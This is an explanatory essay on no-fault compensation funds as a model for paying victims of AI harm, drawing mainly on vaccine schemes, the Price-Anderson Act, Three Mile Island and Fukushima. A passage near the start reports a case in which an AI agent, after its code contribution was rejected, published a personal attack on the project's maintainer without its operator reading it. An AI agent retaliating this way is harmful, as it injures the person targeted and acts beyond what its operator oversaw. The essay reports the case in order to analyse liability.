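# No-fault compensation funds as models for paying victims of AI harm

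## What a no-fault compensation fund does, and what it replaces

A no-fault compensation fund pays people injured by a particular activity without making them prove that anyone was careless. They usually still have to show that the activity caused the injury. Germany opened the first such scheme for vaccine injuries in 1961, and *Global landscape analysis of no-fault compensation programmes for vaccine injuries* (Mungwira, Guillard and colleagues, 2020) found 25 countries running one in 2018. Other funds pay for oil spills and, in New Zealand, for accidental injuries of almost every kind. Lawyers and policy analysts have proposed similar funds for people harmed by AI systems.

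All of these schemes replace or operate alongside ordinary tort lawsuits, the civil claims that injured people bring against whoever caused the harm. A fund's value depends a good deal on how well such a lawsuit would have worked.

### The four hurdles of a lawsuit

To get compensation by suing, an injured person must identify a defendant who has money to pay, prove that the defendant was careless or sold a defective product, and prove that this caused the injury. What the person must prove about the defendant's conduct depends on the liability rule. In *Liability for Accidents* (2005), the economist Steven Shavell distinguishes two. Under negligence, the injurer pays only if he took less care than the standard the court sets. Under strict liability, he pays for any harm he causes, however careful he was. Negligence is the usual rule, and courts keep strict liability mainly for especially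 dangerous activities such as the use of explosives. Strict liability is easier for a court to apply, because the court needs to observe only the harm. To apply negligence well, it must also work out how much care the injurer should have taken and how much he took.

A case from February 2026 shows where each step can fail. The maintainer of a software project rejected a code contribution from an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The agent then wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. According to *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), the person running the agent had reportedly given it wide freedom to find bugs, answer messages and blog, and did not read the post before it appeared.

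Suppose the post had cost the maintainer a job, and the maintainer wanted to sue. The operator might be known only by a pseudonym. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, call an injurer who is never brought to court a "disappearing defendant". The company that trained the underlying model is easier to find, but proving it careless is hard because, as Haykel (2025) points out in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, there are no clear standards for developing or deploying AI against which a court could judge its conduct. To establish causation, the maintainer would generally have to show that the defendant could have foreseen the harm. Yao argues that a developer cannot predict a model's particular outputs, and that a user cannot predict how an agent will pursue a loosely worded goal. Finally, the operator may be a hobbyist with too few assets to pay the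 damages a court would award. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof.

A claimant who meets all these requirements may still not collect, because American states reduce or cancel the award if the injured person was partly to blame. Haykel counts four states and the District of Columbia where a claimant who was one per cent at fault recovers nothing, and twelve states that reduce the award in proportion to fault. Another 33 reduce the award until the claimant's share of fault reaches a threshold, then refuse it entirely. The threshold is 50 per cent in ten of those states and 51 per cent in the other 23. These thresholds could matter a lot for users of AI agents, since a developer can often say that the user gave a vague instruction or handed over a password. Juries may soften the thresholds in practice. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites an earlier comparison by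 Best and Donohue in which juries working under a 51 per cent bar were less likely to put more than half the blame on the victim, but the comparison was observational and cannot establish that the bar was the reason.

Tort law still has a role in compensating victims of AI harm. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that negligence and product liability already supply the basic tools, and that standard rules suffice where an accident traces back to flawed design or inadequate instructions. California's AB 316 also stops defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a complete defence, and Colorado's 2026 law directly addresses how fault is divided. But the cause of an accident can still be hard to trace. *Law Proofing the Future* concedes that even the detailed investigation of the fatal 2018 crash of Uber's self-driving test car in Arizona may not be enough to say whether the cause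 was human oversight, sensor programming or something wider. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whether existing liability law can cope, partly because responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users.

Several moderate obstacles can add up to a large one. Suppose a deserving claimant has a 70 per cent chance of clearing each of the four hurdles, and the chances are independent. The claimant then collects about 24 per cent of the time. Removing the need to prove carelessness raises this to 34 per cent. With a standing fund, the claimant also doesn't have to find a defendant or depend on the defendant's ability to pay. Only causation is left, so the chance of payment rises to 70 per cent. In this example, removing the need to prove fault accounts for less than half of the improvement, and the remaining hurdle, causation, is the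 one that AI seems to make higher.

### Empty pockets and dulled care

Defendants who cannot pay are a problem for safety as well as for victims. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell considers an injurer who has $30,000 and may cause a loss of $100,000. He treats the accident as if it would cost $30,000, since he has no more to lose. Let x be what the injurer spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, L the loss and y the injurer's assets. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L. A risk-neutral injurer under strict liability who has less than L minimises x + p(x)y instead, and so takes too little care.

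A precaution that costs $500 and cuts the chance of the accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent is worth buying, because it saves $1,000 in expected losses. Under strict liability, it saves the injurer with $30,000 only $300, so he skips it. Negligence does somewhat better, because an injurer who takes proper care escapes liability. The same precaution then removes an expected penalty of $600 (2 per cent of $30,000), so he buys it. Both rules fail when the possible harm is large enough relative to the injurer's assets. Shavell's example is a utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing losses in the billions.

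Under a negligence rule, the careful injurer pays nothing for the harm he still causes. He causes an accident 1 per cent of the time, an expected loss of $1,000 each time he engages in the activity. Because he doesn't bear that loss, he will do so too often, as Shavell shows in his survey. Strict liability makes him bear it if he has the assets to pay. Financing a fund with a levy on each use of the activity can do roughly the same.

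Insurance looks like the obvious remedy for empty pockets, but people with few assets have little reason to buy it. If the injurer with $30,000 bought full cover, seven-tenths of his premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on someone else. The state can make cover compulsory. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that this tends to improve care when insurers can observe how careful their customers are, and weakens it when they cannot. It may also shut out some people of modest means whose activity was worth having. Taking less care because someone else bears the loss goes by the name of moral hazard, and a compensation fund is as exposed to it as an insurer. If every AI developer pays the same contribution whatever its safety record, a developer that spends more on safety gets nothing back from the fund for doing so. (Whether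 private insurers will cover AI losses at all is a separate difficulty, and a later section takes it up.)

### Five choices in every scheme

A fund's designers must decide what event triggers payment, who may claim, what the claimant must prove, who pays, and what right to sue the claimant gives up. Mungwira and colleagues evaluated 23 vaccine programmes under six similar headings, and their results show that designs can vary considerably under each.

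The event that triggers compensation can be defined broadly or narrowly. Thirteen of the 23 programmes covered registered vaccines that the authorities recommend, while five covered only vaccines that the law requires or actively recommends. Every programme also required the harm to reach a minimum level of seriousness, which South Korea set at a medical bill of about $260. A vaccination is at least easy to date and record. "Harm by an AI system" has no such clear boundary, so a statute would have to define one.

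Fifteen programmes accepted anyone injured by a vaccine given within their jurisdiction. Denmark, Slovenia and China accepted only citizens. Deadlines for claims ranged from a few years to no limit, which matters when an injury is slow to appear.

Every programme in the survey required a causal link between vaccine and injury. In most, the standard was that the vaccine was more likely than not the cause. The American programme makes this easier for some claimants with an injury table, which lists injuries and the time limits within which the programme presumes causation. Claimants whose injury is not on the list have to prove the link with medical records and expert opinion. Twelve programmes, about half, also paid for injuries that resulted from somebody's negligence, such as a badly made batch. "No-fault" therefore means that the claimant need not prove fault, even if somebody was at fault.

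The money came from government in fifteen programmes. In Finland and Sweden it came from insurers whom the drug companies finance, and China, Japan and South Korea split the bill, with the state covering vaccines on the national schedule and manufacturers covering the rest. For activities that could cause very large losses, four further devices are common, and all of them recur in the proposals for AI:

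- Channelling directs all liability for an accident to one party, such as the operator of a reactor, so that the injured need not work out which supplier's part failed.
- A liability cap is a legal ceiling on what the responsible party or its industry must pay for one incident.
- A retrospective premium is a contribution that members of a pool owe only after one of them has had an accident. It spares them from locking up money in advance, but it is worth only as much as the members' ability to pay on the day.
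- A backstop is a government promise to pay losses above what private cover provides.

When liability is capped, victims bear the loss above the cap unless there is a public backstop, in which case taxpayers bear it. Either way, the company that created the danger does not pay in full for the worst outcomes. The same was true of Shavell's utility, except that its balance sheet set the limit rather than the law.

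Most of the countries that Mungwira and colleagues surveyed let vaccine claimants either sue or claim from the compensation scheme, but not do both at once. New Zealand bars suits for compensatory damages over any injury its scheme covers. Haykel describes two softer versions. American no-fault car insurance leaves the courts open for injuries above a certain severity. The federal Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays victims when the polluter cannot or will not, then tries to recover the money from the polluter. Recovering the money addresses much of the concern about moral hazard, provided the polluter can be found and is solvent.

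### Permission or payment

A fund also settles whether people exposed to a danger can refuse it. The classic treatment is *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972). Under a property rule, anyone who wants what you hold must buy it from you at a price you accept, so you have a veto. Under a liability rule, others can take or destroy it without your agreement if they pay a price the state sets, even if you would have wanted more. *Rethinking Legal Rights* (1986) likewise says that a liability rule lets others compel the transfer and pay damages without negotiating first.

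A legal system might allow this because bargaining can fail even when everyone could gain from a deal. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a town that wants a park on land with 1,000 owners. Each owner values his plot at $8,000, or $8 million in all, and the 100,000 townspeople would together pay $10 million. Yet if enough owners hold out for a share of the surplus, the total demanded passes $10 million and there is no park. Compulsory purchase at an official price solves this problem. Bargaining is even harder with accidents, since a driver would have to negotiate in advance with everybody he might hit and buy from each "the right to knock off an arm or a leg". This would cost so much that many worthwhile activities would stop. Later scholars have disputed other parts of the theory, and *Optional Law in Property* reviews a long debate over whether property rules really are more efficient when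 bargaining is cheap. That debate has little bearing on accidents between strangers, where bargaining is expensive.

Calabresi and Melamed acknowledge that the official price can be too low. An owner may be attached to his land and value it above the price of identical plots next door, and someone who loses an arm can always plausibly deny that he would have sold it. They also describe a third kind of rule, inalienability, under which the state forbids a transaction altogether. They think it may be appropriate where the transaction harms outsiders and that harm has no acceptably objective price.

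A compensation fund is a liability rule. Risk-bearers, the people exposed to a danger that someone else's activity creates, cannot veto a company's decision to train or release an AI model, but they can claim money if it harms them. That claim is worth what the fund actually pays, whatever the statute promises. If a fund accepts two in five valid claims and covers three-quarters of the loss in each, risk-bearers can expect 30 cents for every dollar of harm. Rejection rates, delays and payment caps therefore determine how much of the harm the injurer's side pays for.

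### Three American schemes of different kinds

People who want a fund for AI most often point to three American precedents, which differ in design. The Price-Anderson Act, which governs nuclear accidents, is a liability and insurance pool. It sets out in advance who will be liable and where the money will come from, but the injured still claim under liability law. The vaccine injury programme replaces lawsuits with an administrative process. As *The Ebola Vaccine, Iatrogenic Injuries, and Legal Liability* describes it, the programme pays on a clinical and administrative finding that the vaccine caused the injury, and no court has to find that the supplier did wrong. The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund was a public payment that Congress created after the disaster, with no pool or levy in place beforehand.

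Only the vaccine programme and the September 11th fund are no-fault funds in the strict sense. "Price-Anderson for AI" would be a way to raise money for a very large loss, and its proponents would still need to specify what an injured person must prove to be paid.

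## The Price-Anderson Act: a shared pool for nuclear accidents

In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own and run nuclear reactors. A major accident seemed unlikely, but it could produce claims far beyond the $60 million of liability cover that American insurers could offer. Electricity companies and their suppliers told Congress that they would stay out unless it limited their liability. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The Act was meant to give accident victims money to claim against and to stop the threat of liability from keeping private firms away, according to *SECY-21-0072* (Hanson, 2021), an edited draft of a report by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors.

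The original Act capped liability at $560 million. Private insurance would pay the first $60 million of damages and the federal government the next $500 million. Congress later shifted the government's share to the industry, mainly by adding retrospective premiums in 1975. If an accident used up the private insurance, the owner of every large reactor in the country would owe up to $5 million per reactor. When the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor in November 1982, these premiums could raise $400 million. With $160 million of private insurance, that was enough to cover the full $560 million without federal money.

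By 1982, the cap had been fixed for 25 years, and inflation had reduced its value from about $5 billion to $1.5 billion in 2019 dollars. In 1988 Congress tied the maximum premium to inflation and raised it to $63 million per reactor, which brought the total to $7.3 billion, or nearly $16 billion in 2019 dollars.

### The layers today

Every large reactor site must now carry $500 million of private liability insurance. The average site pays about $1.5 million a year for it, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, and the only seller is American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme split the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. If the money still falls short, they owe a surcharge of up to 5 per cent. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson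 Act* (2025) puts the resulting cap at about $16.3 billion per incident.

| Layer | Who pays | Most it can provide |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | American Nuclear Insurers | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | Owners of 95 reactors, $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge of 5 per cent | The same owners, $7.9 million per reactor | $0.75 billion |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | For Congress to decide | No set amount |

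For damage above the cap, the President must send Congress an estimate of the damage and a plan for "full and prompt compensation", and Congress has committed to considering what to do. But the Act does not guarantee this compensation or say where the money would come from, and a victim could not sue to get it.

In 2024 Congress extended the Act by 40 years, to the end of 2065. The law firm Morgan Lewis describes the extension as little more than a change to a single number. The other amendments concerned the definition of a nuclear incident and accidents that Department of Energy contractors might cause abroad.

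Suppose an accident causes $10 billion of damage. The site's insurance pays the first $500 million, which leaves $9.5 billion for the pool, or $100 million per reactor. The Act limits each year's contribution to $24.7 million per reactor, so collecting the full sum would take just over four years. Because the pool can raise only about $2.3 billion a year, some victims with valid claims could wait years for full payment unless somebody lent the pool money against later contributions. If a court finds that claims may exceed the cap, payments cannot pass 15 per cent of the cap, about $2.4 billion, until the court approves a plan for dividing the money. This prevents earlier claimants from emptying the fund before people whose illnesses appear late can claim.

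The yearly limit is meant to keep the premiums affordable. Using company accounts from 2018, the draft that Hanson edited estimates that reactor owners could afford between $20 million and $50 million a year. Above that, smaller companies and those with several reactors might struggle. The present limit is near the bottom of this range, but one accident can involve several reactors. The Congressional Research Service calculates that simultaneous releases from three reactors at one site would have a combined cap of $47.8 billion, because the retrospective premium would apply three times. If the yearly limit also applied three times, owners would owe up to $74 million a year for each reactor they run, well above the estimated maximum of $50 million.

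The size of the pool also depends on how many reactors are in it. The Congressional Research Service (2018) counted 102, seven more than now, and each departure lowers the cap by about $166 million. New reactors may not make up the difference, because small ones owe less or nothing under the Act. A plant made up of six 120-megawatt reactors counts as a single reactor, so it would owe at most $166 million after an accident elsewhere instead of nearly $1 billion. Reactors below 100 megawatts do not join the pool at all. They are still covered by the 1957 arrangement of modest private insurance followed by federal money, up to a total of $560 million. In 2026 the NRC proposed new rules for licensing very small reactors quickly and in large numbers, and it plans to amend its insurance regulations as part of that change.

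No American nuclear accident has cost more than the first layer provides. In half a century, no one has had to collect the retrospective premium, which makes up more than 90 per cent of the promised money.

### When victims need not prove fault

The Act raises money for damages, but who receives it depends mostly on ordinary liability law. The Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023) contrasts this with the international nuclear treaties, which make the operator alone liable, whether or not it was careless. Under the American Act, a company that designed the reactor or supplied a faulty valve can still be legally liable, but the operator's cover pays on its behalf. For the victim, the effect is much like that of the treaties, since she can bring her claim straight to the operator.

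Victims do not have to prove fault when the NRC declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". To do so, the NRC must find that a substantial amount of radiation or radioactive material has escaped from the site and has caused, or will probably cause, substantial damage to people or property outside it. Operators and their insurers then give up most of their legal defences. They cannot argue that they took proper care, that the victim was partly to blame, or that a public body is immune from suit. They also cannot object that a claim is late if the victim sues within three years of discovering the injury and its cause. Victims must still prove their injury or damage, the amount of their loss, and that the escaped radioactive material caused it.

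Congress added this rule in 1966, when many states would have required proof of negligence. The draft that Hanson edited says the rule matters less now because almost every state has adopted strict liability for nuclear accidents. But if the NRC makes no declaration, a defendant can still contest the standard of care, and federal courts disagree about what that standard is. Several have held that federal safety rules alone define it. On that view, a company that kept its emissions within federal limits is not liable, even if state law would have required more.

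The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for a group of Midwestern states, rejected this in *Mazzocchio v. Cotter Corp.* (2024). Missouri residents blamed their cancers on radioactive material that companies had stored nearby, and the court let them rely on state law. The companies appealed to the Supreme Court. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Leaves Price-Anderson Act Split In Place* reports that the federal government told the Court the ruling was wrong but advised it to wait for a better case. The Court declined to hear the appeal on 18 May 2026. According to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Leaves Door Open to State-Law-Based Tort Liability for Nuclear Licensees* (2026), an operator's exposure to liability now depends on geography. A victim's chance of payment does too.

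### What the pool paid at Three Mile Island

The Act's largest test came on 28 March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers had $140 million available. By the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave, claims staff were ready to advance money for living expenses. They asked families to return any unspent money, and some did, returning several thousand dollars in total. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action by local residents for economic losses.

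The insurers spent about $71 million in total. According to the draft that Hanson edited, $42 million went to compensation and $29 million to expenses, so each dollar of compensation cost another 69 cents to investigate, argue over and deliver. The 2018 edition of the Congressional Research Service's paper put total payments at $151 million, citing an insurance regulators' association, but the 2025 edition uses the NRC's figure. The emergency payments worked very well. They were small and quick, and they covered losses that nobody could seriously dispute.

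Claims for illness were much harder. The NRC decided that the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, because it did not meet the criterion for radiation release. The agency made no finding on whether the damage was substantial. The campaign group Public Citizen had petitioned for a declaration in July 1979. According to a later NRC notice, the agency treated this part of the petition as a comment on its own inquiry, which it closed in April 1980. Public Citizen did not receive a formal refusal until 2000. Its *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary* sharply contrasts the decision with the position of local people who by then had cancer.

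Residents who blamed their illnesses on the accident therefore had to win ordinary lawsuits. In 1991 the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania held that federal safety rules set the standard of care. In 1999 the same court upheld judgment against ten test plaintiffs because they had no admissible evidence that they had received enough radiation to cause their cancers. The litigation ended in 2003, 24 years after the accident. The NRC maintains that the accident had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

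These claims would probably have failed even with a declaration, since a declaration removes the need to prove fault but not causation. Causation is especially hard to prove for radiation because cancer is common and nothing in a tumour shows what caused it. Suppose a town would normally see 1,000 cancers, and a release of radiation adds 50. Each of the 1,050 patients has less than a 5 per cent chance of being one of the 50. If the law requires each patient to show that radiation was more likely than not the cause, and nothing else distinguishes the patients, all of them lose, although the release made 50 people ill. A fund could instead pay every patient about 5 per cent of their loss, but Price-Anderson does not do this.

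### Why the Supreme Court upheld the cap

Before the accident, environmental groups in North Carolina that opposed nuclear power had challenged the cap in court. They argued that it violated the Constitution because it failed to guarantee victims adequate compensation and treated people injured by a nuclear accident worse than people injured by any other industrial accident. The federal trial court agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed its decision in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978).

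The Court held that Congress could reasonably limit liability to attract private companies to nuclear power, and that this aim also justified treating nuclear victims differently from others. It answered the complaint about inadequate compensation by saying that victims might well recover less without a cap. A catastrophic accident could exhaust the resources of a utility or parts manufacturer early on, leaving victims with judgments that nobody could pay. The Court considered $560 million, plus Congress's promise to take any further action needed, to be "a fair and reasonable substitute" for such an uncertain recovery.

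The trial court had also found that the cap encouraged companies to be careless. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that the cap did not loosen the licensing process and that the utility itself would probably suffer the largest losses in an accident. The Three Mile Island accident a year later supported the second point. Cleaning up the site cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times what the insurers spent on claims from the public and the associated legal costs. But this holds only for accidents whose damage stays mostly on the site. If an accident contaminated a city, the public's losses could be many times the utility's.

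The comparison with a bankrupt utility is the strongest part of the ruling. Suppose an accident does $20 billion of damage and the utility has $5 billion in assets. Without the Act, victims can take the $5 billion and whatever insurance the utility had bought, then pursue any suppliers who were at fault. Under the Act, they can collect $16.3 billion. The cap hurts them only if they could otherwise have collected more than that, perhaps from a very large utility or a supplier such as General Electric. The part about Congress's promise is less convincing. Congress can change its mind, and by 1978 inflation had already cut the value of the $560 million actually in place by more than half. The Court also decided only whether the cap was a rational choice, and people still disagree about whether it was a good one.

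### How large is the subsidy?

Critics call the cap a subsidy because nuclear companies would not pay the full cost of the worst accidents they might cause. The NRC's figures show that these costs could exceed the cap. For the 2021 report, it collected the most severe accident costs that reactor owners had projected in licence renewal applications. These ranged from $6 billion to $57 billion for losses outside the plant. The Fukushima accident in Japan caused even larger losses.

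The value of the subsidy depends on how often such accidents happen. The same draft gives a 5 per cent chance of an accident that damages a reactor core over ten years, which makes sense only as a figure for the whole American fleet of 94 reactors. That is about one accident per 19,000 years of reactor operation. If, very pessimistically, every such accident caused $57 billion of damage, about $40.5 billion more than today's cap, the expected uncovered loss would be about $2.2 million per reactor each year. If only one core accident in ten were that bad, the expected loss from those accidents would be about $215,000. With damage of $200 billion, both figures would be about four and a half times as high.

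These calculations are rough, and nobody knows the chance of the worst accidents well. They also leave out the extra an insurer would charge for taking on a risk that could ruin it. But a large reactor sells hundreds of millions of dollars of electricity a year, so even the highest figure, about $10 million, is at most a few per cent of its revenue. The subsidy seems modest as a share of the cost of nuclear power, unless severe accidents are much more likely than the NRC believes.

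Companies told Congress that they could not do without the cap because even a small chance of bankruptcy can stop directors from approving a project and bankers from lending, even when the expected cost is low. This still happens. In July 2026, *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026), a Financial Times report reproduced by nuclear-news, described Japanese state-backed lenders holding up a reactor project in Tennessee and Alabama for fear of liability for a meltdown. The lenders were worried even though the Act protects anyone who might be liable. American officials had assured them that they would owe nothing, but had not put it in writing.

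The industry's main reply to the charge of subsidy is that the Act serves victims. The Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group (2021), which speaks for companies that work at government nuclear sites, argues that without the Act compensation would be slower, less predictable and possibly inadequate. It points to emergency payments, a single federal court for all claims, and the waiver of defences after a large accident. The group has an obvious interest in the Act, since the government pays all of its members' liability, but Three Mile Island supports its point about emergency payments. Supporters add that taxpayers have paid almost nothing. This is true so far, but it is little guide to the cost of an accident above the cap, and taxpayers' responsibility for that cost is unpriced and undefined.

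Both sides have a point, because they compare the Act with different alternatives. The Act is a subsidy compared with a world in which every company could pay for all the harm it caused. But if utilities would otherwise go bankrupt, the Act brings in money from companies that had nothing to do with the accident, and victims may well receive more than they would without it.

### What keeps operators careful

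A shared pool weakens the ordinary financial reason to prevent accidents, so other controls have to make up for the weaker incentive. In the $10 billion example, the owner of the failed reactor contributes $100 million for it, or 1 per cent of the damage to the public. Every other owner contributes the same amount for a reactor that did not fail. The owner of the failed reactor also loses it and must clean up the site, but the NRC requires each site to carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance against these losses.

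The most important safeguard is licensing. Nobody can run a reactor without the NRC's permission, and the NRC can enforce its detailed safety rules before an accident happens, without having to show that the company could pay for one. The Supreme Court relied on this in *Duke Power*, so changes to licensing also change the case for the cap. In 2026 the NRC proposed its most comprehensive revision of reactor licensing in decades. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said that the proposal removes "unnecessary conservatism", and the agency says that it draws on decades of operating experience. If the NRC is right, reactors will be cheaper and no less safe, but the liability system will do little to correct a mistake, because most of the cost of an accident would fall on other operators and the public.

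Insurers provide a second check. American Nuclear Insurers stands to lose the first $500 million, so it has reason to send engineers to inspect the plants it covers and to press for repairs. Shavell's work on compulsory insurance would suggest that this helps only to the extent that an insurer can see how careful its customer is. A reactor is easier to inspect than most things because it stays in one place and changes slowly. But the insurers' stake is only about 3 per cent of the maximum payout, and the retrospective premium covers nearly all the rest.

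That premium gives each owner a reason to care about safety at other owners' plants. A company with 20 reactors would owe up to $3.3 billion for an accident at a competitor's site. In principle, this should lead owners to police one another, and since 1979 they have done so through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its inspection teams include staff from other nuclear companies, who can recognise poor practice because they do the same work. The teams report to the plant's management rather than to the public, which makes it easier for staff to admit problems but harder for outsiders to judge whether the reviews are tough enough.

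The timing suggests that the retrospective premium did not prompt the owners to found INPO. Retrospective premiums had existed since 1975, and the owners founded INPO in December 1979, nine months after Three Mile Island. At $5 million per reactor, the premium had given them little to fear, but the accident threatened the whole industry. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an opinion piece by the management scholar Akhil Bhardwaj, reports that public support for nuclear power fell from 69 per cent in 1977 to 46 per cent in 1979. Bhardwaj holds that this kind of peer review works only when a public authority backs it, and that without one it can turn into a cartel or a public-relations exercise. In the nuclear industry, the NRC can shut a plant down if its owner ignores the reviewers' findings.

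The government uses penalties where it has removed liability altogether. The Department of Energy covers the full liability of the contractors who run its nuclear sites, up to $16.6 billion per incident, so even a careless contractor would pay nothing to injured members of the public. Congress therefore allowed the department to fine contractors for breaking safety rules, whether or not an accident follows, and made knowing and wilful violations a crime for their directors and employees. A fine for a breach can deter even a company that could never pay for a disaster, provided inspectors find the breach before an accident happens. For non-profit contractors, however, the fines cannot exceed the fees they earn under the contract.

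## Fukushima and Chernobyl: nuclear losses larger than the cover

Unlike the American pool, Japan's system has faced an accident that cost far more than the insured layer. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Three reactors released radiation, and about 80,000 people had to leave the area. The plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), has since paid nearly 100 times the compensation that the law had required it to have ready.

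### Unlimited liability with limited cover

Under a 1961 law, the operator of a Japanese reactor is strictly and exclusively liable for nuclear damage, with no cap on what it owes. Victims must still prove that the plant caused their loss.

The law required each operator to have a minimum amount of money available, which at the time of the accident was ¥120 billion per site, or about $1.5 billion. The minimum had been ¥60 billion until an amendment in 2009, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Japan's Compensation System for Nuclear Damage* (2012), a collection of translated laws and expert commentaries. Private insurers covered ordinary accidents but would not insure against earthquakes, volcanic eruptions or tsunamis, so the government covered those up to the same amount for a yearly fee.

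Officials apparently thought such a disaster very unlikely when they set the fee. They had to base it on the probability of a payout, plus administrative costs, and they charged 0.03 per cent of the sum covered each year, or ¥36 million per site. Even if none of that went on administration, it would fund one full payout per site about every 3,300 years. In April 2012 the government raised the fee to 0.2 per cent, enough for one every 500 years.

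Japanese law exempts a nuclear operator from liability when "a grave natural disaster of an exceptional character" causes the damage. In 1961 the government told the Diet, Japan's parliament, that this meant situations "completely beyond all imagination". In 2011 it concluded that the earthquake and tsunami did not qualify, given the size of earlier disasters around the world, and TEPCO asked for help on that basis. If the exemption had applied, victims would have had no claim against TEPCO. The government would have had a general duty to help them, but the law set no amount.

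### Keeping TEPCO alive to pay

TEPCO could not pay the claims alone. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the company lost a record ¥1.25 trillion ($16 billion) in the year to March 2011 and that its credit rating had fallen to junk. Such a company would normally go through bankruptcy, but the government prevented this. Yasufumi Takahashi, a government official, explains why in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency collection.

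The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Act on Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (1961), an English translation of the liability law, gives victims first claim on the insurance money. If TEPCO had gone bankrupt, their claims for anything more would have ranked behind its bondholders and level with its other ordinary creditors. Suppose TEPCO's assets had fetched ¥6 trillion, with ¥5 trillion going to bondholders, and it had owed victims ¥11 trillion and other ordinary creditors ¥3 trillion. Victims and those creditors would each have received about 7 per cent of their claims. Victims would also have had to wait until the proceedings ended, and in a liquidation they could not have claimed for losses that arose later. New investors were unlikely to rescue the company, because nobody knew how much it would eventually owe.

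Critics objected that saving TEPCO would also protect shareholders and banks, who ought to bear the loss. Takahashi shows that victims needed public money, but this does not fully answer the critics, because the state could have paid victims directly and let TEPCO go bankrupt. It did make some direct payments to tourism businesses in 2011, and took over their claims against TEPCO in return. Takahashi's better argument for keeping the company going is that bankruptcy might have disrupted the emergency work at the plant and the supply of electricity.

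The 1961 law provided for state aid only if the government thought it necessary and the Diet approved. In August 2011 the Diet agreed to create the Nuclear Damage Compensation Facilitation Corporation. The government gives the Corporation special bonds, which it can exchange for cash whenever TEPCO needs money. It passes the cash to TEPCO, which pays the victims. The money TEPCO receives is formally a grant that it has no duty to repay. Instead, every nuclear operator pays the Corporation a yearly contribution, and TEPCO pays an additional one. The Corporation also bought ¥1 trillion of TEPCO shares in July 2012, which gave it control of the company.

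Other electricity companies therefore had to help pay for TEPCO's accident through a scheme created afterwards. Most of their own reactors also stopped in the aftermath, so they owed contributions while losing income from those plants. The retrospective premiums in the American pool have the same weakness, because a serious accident could lead regulators to shut similar reactors just as their owners' payments fell due.

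In October 2011 an official committee estimated that compensation would cost about ¥4.5 trillion. By August 2026, according to TEPCO (2026), the company had received ¥11.55 trillion in grants and ¥188.9 billion under its agreements with the government, and it expected its payments to exceed that total by the end of September. The ¥188.9 billion came from cover arranged before the accident and made up 1.6 per cent of the money received. It is above ¥120 billion because the nearby Fukushima Daini plant had its own cover.

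### Deciding who was owed what

TEPCO's first claim form was 60 pages long and came with a 160-page guide. It asked for receipts and proof of past income from people who had fled their homes, some of which the tsunami had destroyed. After heavy criticism, TEPCO simplified the form several times.

Official guidelines made most claims easier to settle. Within seven weeks of the accident, a government-appointed committee of experts published the first list of losses that TEPCO should pay for, and it soon added standard amounts. Evacuees could claim ¥100,000 a month for mental anguish, or ¥6 million as a lump sum if they came from an area where return would be difficult for years. The committee presumed that land and buildings in those areas had lost all their value. In places where people had chosen to leave without an order, it recommended ¥400,000 for each child or pregnant woman and ¥80,000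 for everyone else, whether or not they had left.

These rules largely avoided the problem of proving causation, which had defeated the cancer claimants at Three Mile Island. People claiming for evacuation or anxiety mainly had to show where they had lived, though anyone who blamed an illness on radiation still had to prove the connection. The guidelines also covered "rumour-related" losses, such as those of farmers and hotels whose customers stayed away out of fear, which were harder to measure. TEPCO initially deducted 20 per cent from tourism claims for the effects of the earthquake and tsunami. Many tourism businesses in the region refused to claim until it reduced the deduction.

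The guidelines had no legal force, but TEPCO and most claimants used them. By October 2012 TEPCO had settled about 298,000 of some 373,000 applications, not counting those for voluntary evacuation. People who disagreed with TEPCO could go to court or to a dispute centre that offered mediation. The centre aimed to settle each case within three months, but in its first nine months it received 2,432 applications and settled only 153. It attributed the delays partly to its own caution about setting precedents and partly to TEPCO's reluctance to consider losses that the guidelines did not mention.

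By April 2025 about 65 per cent of the final compensation had gone to businesses and other organisations, a category that includes decontamination costs. TEPCO's *Records of Applications and Payouts for compensation of Nuclear Damage* (2025) lists nearly two million cases of voluntary evacuation, with an average payment of about ¥225,000. The average for other cases involving individuals was about ¥3.1 million.

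Some claimants are still in court. Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026) reports that a court awarded 103 of 221 plaintiffs about ¥870,000 each in September 2026. The court held TEPCO liable regardless of negligence. Following a 2022 Supreme Court ruling, it rejected the claim against the government because the accident might well have happened even with stricter regulation. The state has therefore financed most of the compensation without being legally liable for the accident.

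### Who finally bears the cost

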